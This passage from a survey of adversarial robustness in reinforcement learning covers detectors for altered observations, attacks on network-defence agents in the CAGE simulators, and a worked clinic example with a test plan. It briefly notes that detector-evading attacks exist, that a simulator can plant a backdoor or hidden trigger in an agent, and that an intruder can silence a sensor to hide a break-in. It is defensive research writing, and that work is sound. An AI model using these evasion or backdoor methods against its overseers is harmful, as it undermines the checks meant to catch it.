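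The method has other limitations. The adversary can find a level that separates the two goals only if the training levels include one or its edits can create one. The reward must also be correct in rare levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. The experiments measured generalisation but did not include attacks on the finished agent. A wrong goal could also be a security problem, because an attacker who knew that the mouse goes to the corner could put a trap there.

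### Detecting altered observations

A designer can also try to detect false observations instead of training the policy to ignore them. Lin (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used a network that predicts the next frame from earlier frames and actions. If the policy would act very differently on the predicted frame and the observed one, the system flags an attack and uses the predicted frame to choose the action. In five Atari games, this method detected attacks and preserved reward better than the defences Lin compared it with.

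Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use the shape of the policy's output around each observation. Let $a^*$ be the action the policy prefers at $s$, and let $J(x)=-\log\pi(a^*\mid x)$, which is small where the policy is confident in $a^*$. They take a small step $v$ based on the gradient of $J$ and compute

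$$\mathcal{L}(s)=J(s+v)-J(s)-\nabla J(s)\cdot v$$

This measures how sharply $J$ curves by how far it departs from a straight line. An attacker searches near the true observation for one that makes a wrong action look best, and stops when small changes no longer help. At that point, $J$ cannot curve steeply downwards in any direction. Downward curves are more common at ordinary observations, which do not come from such a search. The detector records the usual range of $\mathcal{L}$ in clean play and flags observations whose $\mathcal{L}$ falls far outside it.

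Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report that the detector also works against attacks designed to evade it. Few other studies of these methods test a defence against such attacks. They measured detection, which is only one part of security. They report detection rates at a setting where one clean observation in 100 causes a false alarm. At that rate, a car that made ten decisions a second would have a false alarm about every ten seconds.

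The agent must then respond to each alarm. Schott and colleagues note in their survey that skipping suspicious observations suits tasks that don't require an action at every step. Other systems are designed to repair the observation. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) combines a detector with a network that removes the disturbance.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that cleans every observation without first checking whether it has been altered. The defence processes each observation in three ways (adding random noise, reconstructing it with a network trained on clean data, and keeping only its main patterns) and averages the results. In simulated motorway driving, an attack cut the average reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and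 raised the collision rate from 3 to 50 per cent. With the defence, the average reward under attack was 18.38 and the collision rate was 9 per cent. These figures measure robustness to one gradient attack, which the researchers computed from the policy alone. An attacker who knew about the cleaning and included it in the calculation might do much more damage.

*Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes attacks that no detector can catch, because the false observations can follow the same statistical pattern as real ones even when the changes are large. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an attacker who sits between the agent and its environment. The paper's detection algorithm catches the attack with high probability given enough time, but only if the agent's knowledge relative to the attacker's meets a certain condition.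 *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two existing detectors and found that they caught its learned attack much less often than most older attacks.

Like the backdoor detectors, these systems can mistake an unfamiliar but genuine observation for an attack. GRAM does not need to distinguish the two, because any unfamiliar observation makes the robot act cautiously. But the robot learned this cautious behaviour by training against pushes, so the behaviour may not be safe when the observations are false.

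## What the designer of a defence needs to know, with network defence as the example

An agent that defends a computer network has to cope with false observations, unfamiliar conditions and an intelligent attacker all at once. It observes security alerts, which miss some break-ins and often go off when nothing is wrong. Staff add and remove machines, and attackers change their methods when a defence works. The agent can usually inspect a machine, cut it off from the network or restore it to a clean state. It loses reward when an attacker controls a machine or when its own actions stop people from working.

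Much of the research uses the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions on simulated networks. The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines, including a critical server that the attacker tries to disrupt. One scripted attacker, B-line, takes the quickest route to the server, while the other, Meander, takes over each part of the network before moving to the next. In CAGE 4, five agents each defend part of a larger network whose layout varies between episodes. Scores in both are penalties, so the best score is zero.

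### Common flaws in the research

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and checks each for 11 pitfalls.

| Pitfall | Fully present | Fully or partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 42% | 71% |
| Training settings missing | 32% | 68% |
| No analysis of how much results vary between training runs | 58% | 67% |
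| Incomplete information treated as complete | 30% | 61% |
| Decision process not fully described | 6% | 59% |
| No allowance for attackers or conditions that change | 35% | 55% |
| Gains that may come from the set-up and not from learning | 23% | 50% |
| Weak case for using reinforcement learning at all | 12% | 44% |
| Oversimplified environment | 18% | 41% |
| Decision process that does not match the security task | 26% | 35% |
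| Assumptions that real use cannot meet | 15% | 29% |

Every paper had at least two of these flaws, and the average paper had 5.8. Only seven of the papers were about automated network defence, so the percentages describe the wider field. The most common way to ignore change was to assume that other parties, such as the attacker, never change their behaviour.

McFadden and colleagues also showed that a small assumption about who moves first can greatly change an agent's score. In a copy of CAGE 2, they trained an agent that always moved before the attacker. It scored −17.2 under that rule and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The agent had come to depend on the simulator's turn order, which real networks don't have.

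### Unfamiliar network layouts

Many network defenders receive a fixed list of machines and learn what each position in the list means. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, represent the network as a graph instead, with a point for each machine and a line for each connection. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers that describes machine $i$, each layer of their neural network computes roughly

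$$h_i'=\sigma\big(W\,\bar h_i+b\big)$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average over the machine and its neighbours, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The weights $W$ and $b$ are the same for every machine, so the order of the machines doesn't matter. The agent then scores every action on every machine, and a larger network simply gives it more scores to compare.

King and colleagues trained agents on one random network of 40 machines and tested them on 50 others of the same size. On a scale where 1 means the attacker never took a machine, their best agent scored 0.996 and two earlier methods scored 0.17 and 0.20. The same design scored 0.56 when they trained and tested it on networks of 20 machines, so the design does not generalise equally well in every setting.

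In CAGE 2, changing the order of the machines altered the graph agents' scores by less than 2 per cent, while a version that relied on a fixed order did almost as badly as an agent that acted at random. On the familiar network, the best graph agent's penalties were about 5 per cent higher than the fixed-order version's, a small loss for an agent that can cope with new layouts. But adding eight desktops made the graph agents clearly worse. In the CAGE 4 competition, King and colleagues' agent beat every other learned agent but finished fifth, behind four hand-written ones.

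They also tested the winner of CAGE 2, an agent from Cardiff University that has a separate policy for each scripted attacker and chooses between them. When the attackers did nothing half the time, the Cardiff agent's score worsened by up to 1,982 per cent, because it misclassified the slow Meander as B-line and used the wrong policy. The attacker was weaker, but it no longer resembled either attacker from training.

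### Attackers trained against a finished defender

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, tested five published defenders against adaptive attackers. They froze each defender and trained a language model against it. The model read a summary of earlier attacks in the simulator and proposed a new plan, which a second model turned into a program. The program's results determined the first model's reward. For comparison, they trained an attacker against each defender with ordinary reinforcement learning.

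The table gives the defender's return against each attacker. The last row comes from another simulator, CyberWheel, where good defence earns a positive return.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph agent from King and colleagues | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| HMARL3, a hierarchical team | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| HMARL4, a hierarchical team | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
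| MARL, a team of independent learners | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO agent in CyberWheel | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

The language-model attackers made the four CAGE 4 defenders' returns 628 per cent worse on average. This percentage depends heavily on the defenders' returns against the scripted attacker. HMARL4 had the lowest return against the language-model attackers but the smallest percentage loss, because it had already done badly against the scripted one.

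The graph agent can defend layouts it was not trained on, but its penalties rose tenfold when the attacker could learn. Generalisation over layouts therefore did not make it secure. These results come from simulators, so they do not show how often such attacks would succeed on real networks. The language model that did the planning had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might do more damage.

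As in the Go experiments, an attacker that learns badly can make a defence look strong. Against HMARL4, the attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did less harm than the scripted one, although in CyberWheel an attacker trained the same way did slightly more harm than the language model did.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) studied what happens when attackers gain new abilities. In an extended version of CAGE 2, the attacker could also flood machines with traffic and break in with a 10 per cent chance of detection instead of 95 per cent. They measured success by the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server.

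The two scripted attackers never succeeded against the Cardiff agent, but a trained attacker with no new abilities succeeded in 66 per cent of steps. This depended on rewarding the attacker for each stage of progress, since one trained on the simulator's standard reward succeeded in only 3 per cent. A trained attacker with the original abilities never succeeded against KEEP, a newer graph-based defender, but the success rate rose to 63 per cent when the attacker had both new abilities.

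Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against this attacker and the two scripted ones. Its return against the trained attacker improved from −894.1 to −39.7, and the attacker no longer succeeded. Its penalties rose from 14.9 to 21.2 against B-line and from 16.8 to 18.8 against Meander, which are small increases compared with that gain. But they tested the retrained KEEP only against attackers it had trained against. A new attacker might still beat it, as new adversaries beat each defended version of KataGo.

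### Training against several types of attacker

Attackers also differ in what they want. In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) trained defenders against a ransomware attacker, who needs to control 80 per cent of the machines, and a targeted intruder, who wants the data on one machine. The defenders' sensors caught 60 per cent of attacks and reported 10 per cent of harmless activity as an attack.

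Defenders trained against both types of attacker, ransomware and a targeted intruder, won more often on average than those trained against one. Averaged over both types, a defender whose training opponent alternated between them at random won 17.25 per cent of games, and one with a separate sub-policy for each type won 17.6 per cent. But no defender won more than 4.6 per cent of games against the targeted intruder, or more than 31 per cent against ransomware. Galinkin and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the imperfect alerts.

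McFadden and colleagues found a similar pattern in their copy of CAGE 2.

| Attacker in training | Return against B-line | Return against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

Compared with training on B-line alone, training on both attackers improved the agents' worse result across the two but lowered their return against B-line. Training on Meander alone gave almost the same worst result, so the improvement did not require training on more than one attacker. On an even mixture of attackers, the agents trained on B-line alone scored −61.4 and those trained on both scored −60.2, too close to tell which is better.

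### False alerts on a more realistic network

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) moved defenders from a simulator to a network of 37 virtual machines with real software. Simulated staff sent emails and opened files while an automated attacker worked for two hours. The defender could shut machines down or block their traffic to other parts of the network. The table gives the average total penalty for break-ins and lost service, so lower is better.

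| Defender | Attacker on a direct route | Attacker that explores |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, trained with faulty alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Training with faulty alerts more than halved the learned agent's costs against the direct attacker, but doing nothing led to even lower costs. This was because false alerts led the agents to shut down healthy machines. The five human defenders, who all had experience reading security logs, were much better at ignoring false alerts, though five people are too few for a precise comparison.

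Changing the layout by removing some of three machines before an episode made no significant difference to any of the agents, but ordinary staff activity raised the better agent's costs against the direct attacker by about 80 per cent. A designer who had tested only new layouts would have missed the change with the largest effect.

### A small invented network

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 25 specialists. It recommends describing the network, the attackers, the limits on the defender and the main uncertainties before building a simulator. The rest of this section describes these four things for an invented clinic.

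The clinic has eight desktops, a mail server, a booking server, a backup server and a server with patient records. An agent checks the alerts every five minutes and can isolate any machine. Each machine has two sensors, one on the machine and one that watches its network traffic. Each sensor detects a break-in 60 per cent of the time and gives a false alert in 3 per cent of checks on a healthy machine. A break-in is under way on the records server at one check in 1,000.

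The penalty is 20 units of lost work for isolating the records server and 500 for failing to stop a break-in there. The model follows Nyberg and Johnson's *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, which includes false alerts, missed alerts and a penalty for every defensive action. Without that penalty, an agent could protect the clinic perfectly by disconnecting everything.

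### Who the attacker is and what they can reach

The clinic might face criminals who want to lock most of its machines and demand a ransom, and to them every machine matters. It might instead face an intruder who wants one patient's file and cares most about the shortest path to the records server. If any desktop can connect to that server, one stolen staff password may put the intruder a single step away from it.

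The designer also has to know which machines the agent cannot observe or control. In Nyberg and colleagues' network, the attacker started from a machine with no sensor, so no defender could remove the attacker completely. In the clinic, an old printer might be such a machine.

The designer also needs to know whether an attacker could get a copy of the agent. If a company sells the same trained agent to 1,000 clinics, an attacker can obtain a copy and practise against it, as the attackers in Masukawa and colleagues' study did in simulation. If the clinic has the only copy, an attacker has to learn from live attempts, which are slower and may raise alarms. The threat model should include practice against a copy unless the designer has good reason to rule it out.

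### Which changes to expect, and in what combination

The clinic will replace desktops, install new software and sometimes open at night. The designer needs to know how large each change is likely to be and which changes tend to happen together. A new booking system, for example, may bring new servers, unfamiliar traffic and staff who keep mistyping their passwords.

Even with two sensors, it matters how often false alerts occur together. If each sensor gives a false alert in 3 per cent of checks on a healthy machine, and these alerts are independent, both sensors give one in $0.03^2$, or 0.09 per cent, of checks. Doubling one sensor's false alert rate doubles this figure, and doubling both rates quadruples it. If a nightly backup sets off both sensors together in 1 per cent of checks, double false alerts are more than ten times as common as they would be if the alerts were independent. Testing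 each sensor separately would not reveal this shared cause.

### Whether a disturbance can change the right action

The agent should isolate the records server when the probability of a break-in is above $20/500$, or 4 per cent, because the expected damage then exceeds the loss from isolating it. The odds of a break-in start at about 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, each alert multiplies them by $0.6/0.03=20$, and each silent sensor multiplies them by $0.4/0.97\approx0.41$.

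| Alerts | Probability of a break-in | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | Leave the server on |
| One | 0.8% | Leave the server on |
| Two | 29% | Isolate it |

An intruder who silences one sensor leaves the agent with at most one alert, so the agent treats the break-in as a false alarm. The consistency assumption fails here because silencing the sensor changes the right action for what the agent observes. No policy that relies only on the two readings from a single check can reliably tell such a break-in from a false alarm.

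An intruder on a desktop could also do the opposite and imitate an attack on the records server, setting off both sensors so that the agent takes the server offline. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), in *Network Defense is Not a Game*, argue that such indirect deception is a more realistic threat than tampering with the agent's inputs, which encryption and other ordinary protections can prevent. In their simulated network of ten machines, an attacker who added only normal-looking actions stole the protected data most of the time, and the agent failed to learn a suitable policy against this attacker.

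Better information can improve a defence even when a change of policy would not. Suppose the clinic adds a third independent sensor and the intruder can still silence only one. If two of the three sensors raise an alert, the probability of a break-in is about 14 per cent, so the agent should isolate the server. It would then catch 36 per cent of break-ins despite the silenced sensor, but it would also make about three times as many false isolations as with two sensors.

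### What each level of protection costs

The next table compares the expected cost of three rules for the records server, with its original two sensors, over 100,000 checks. The figures are based on the assumptions that each check is a separate case and that isolation prevents all the damage.

| Rule | No break-ins | Ordinary break-ins | Break-ins with one sensor silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never isolate | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
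| Isolate on two alerts | 1,800 | 34,500 | 51,800 |
| Isolate on any alert | 118,200 | 127,800 | 139,300 |

The first column of figures shows how much natural return each rule loses. Waiting for two alerts loses little of this return and prevents about a third of the damage from ordinary break-ins. Once the intruder can silence a sensor, the rule no longer prevents any damage, but it still causes false isolations at the clinic.

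The best rule depends on how harmful a break-in is. With both sensors working, isolating on any alert becomes better than waiting for two if the harm from a break-in is raised from 500 units to more than about 2,440. In Nyberg and colleagues' results, against the direct attacker and with staff present, the better agent prevented 1,228 units of harm from break-ins but caused 4,157 units of lost service. Break-ins would have to be about 3.4 times as harmful for that agent to do better than no defence.

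### Whether to trust the simulator and the data

Hicks and colleagues warn against "magic" observations, which a simulator can supply but a real network cannot, such as a direct list of the machines an attacker controls. They recommend checking that actions and observations in the simulator match those of real software. The clinic could connect a few spare machines, stage some break-ins and compare the alerts with the simulated ones.

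Even an accurate simulator can be used to plant a backdoor in an agent, as the simulator attacks showed. The clinic therefore needs a record of who supplied or changed the simulator, the training data and the agent's weights. It also needs to be careful with its own logs, because if an intruder was already in the network when the clinic recorded its "normal" traffic, the agent may learn to treat the intruder's activity as harmless.

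### What happens when the agent meets something unfamiliar

Suppose the clinic installs an X-ray machine that sends large files to the records server at night. The agent has never seen such traffic. The designer should decide in advance whether the agent carries on as usual, isolates the machine or asks a person.

The answer can differ between machines. If isolating a desktop does only 2 units of damage and a break-in there could also do 500, isolation makes sense when the probability of a break-in is above 0.4 per cent, so a single alert is enough. For the records server, the agent might ask a person before isolating it. Someone has to be available to respond, and an attacker could keep that person busy with many strange but harmless events. The designer needs to know how many requests the staff can handle in an hour, and what the agent does when nobody answers.

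### What can be measured and what must be assumed

| Question | Measurable today | Must be assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Which machines can connect to which, and how well trained attackers do against the agent | The real attacker's goals, budget and future tools |
| Expected changes | Past changes, and the agent's return under any combination that a test network can reproduce | The size and frequency of changes that have never happened |
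| Right action | False alerts in normal use and missed alerts in staged break-ins | How well sensors detect new methods, and how many an attacker can alter at once |
| Cost of protection | Downtime that the agent causes | How often serious break-ins will happen and how much harm they will do |
| Trust | How closely the simulator matches real machines, and who had recorded access | That the records are complete, the logs are clean and the agent has no hidden trigger |
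| Unfamiliar events | How the agent and staff respond to staged surprises | That real surprises will resemble the staged ones |

The designer can vary each assumption to see whether the choice of defence changes. In the clinic, waiting for two alerts is the best of the three rules if the intruder cannot silence a sensor. It is slightly worse than doing nothing if the intruder always can. The designer should therefore investigate whether the intruder can silence a sensor before training further.

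### A test plan

Results can vary greatly between training runs, so the designer should train several copies of the agent from different random starts. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five and prefer 20 or more. The designer then freezes every copy and runs the same tests on the copies, a defender that does nothing, a simple rule and, where possible, people.

1. **Familiar conditions.** Run the clinic's usual network without an attacker, then with the attackers from training. The run without an attacker gives the natural return and the downtime from false alerts.
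2. **Unseen networks.** Keep the same attackers and use, say, 50 layouts that played no part in training, some of them larger than the clinic. Report the average and the worst layout.
3. **Compound shifts.** Choose four changes, such as new software, night work, a failed sensor and delayed alerts. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, few enough to test them all. Use the same starting situations each time, so that failures caused only by a combination become visible.
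4. **New attackers.** Train attackers against each frozen copy, using several methods and several random starts. Report the result of the most harmful attacker and the computing time it needed. Repeat the test with an ability that was missing from the agent's training.
5. **Everything together.** Train new attackers on unseen networks with compound shifts. The earlier results cannot predict this one, because an attacker may learn to wait for the night when a sensor fails.

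Each test needs its own line in the results, with damage from attacks and downtime caused by the defence in separate columns. In Galinkin and colleagues' experiment, the defender won 17 per cent of the time on average, but almost never against one type of attacker. Hicks and colleagues advise against relying on average reward and suggest reporting which machines attackers reach and how often.

The number of test episodes limits what a good result can show. If an attacker fails in all 300 independent episodes, its true success rate is probably below 1 per cent, because an attacker with a 1 per cent success rate would fail in all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent bound applies only to the attacker tested.

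If the designer retrains the agent after a poor result, they need to test the new version against newly trained attackers and on network layouts they did not use to improve it.
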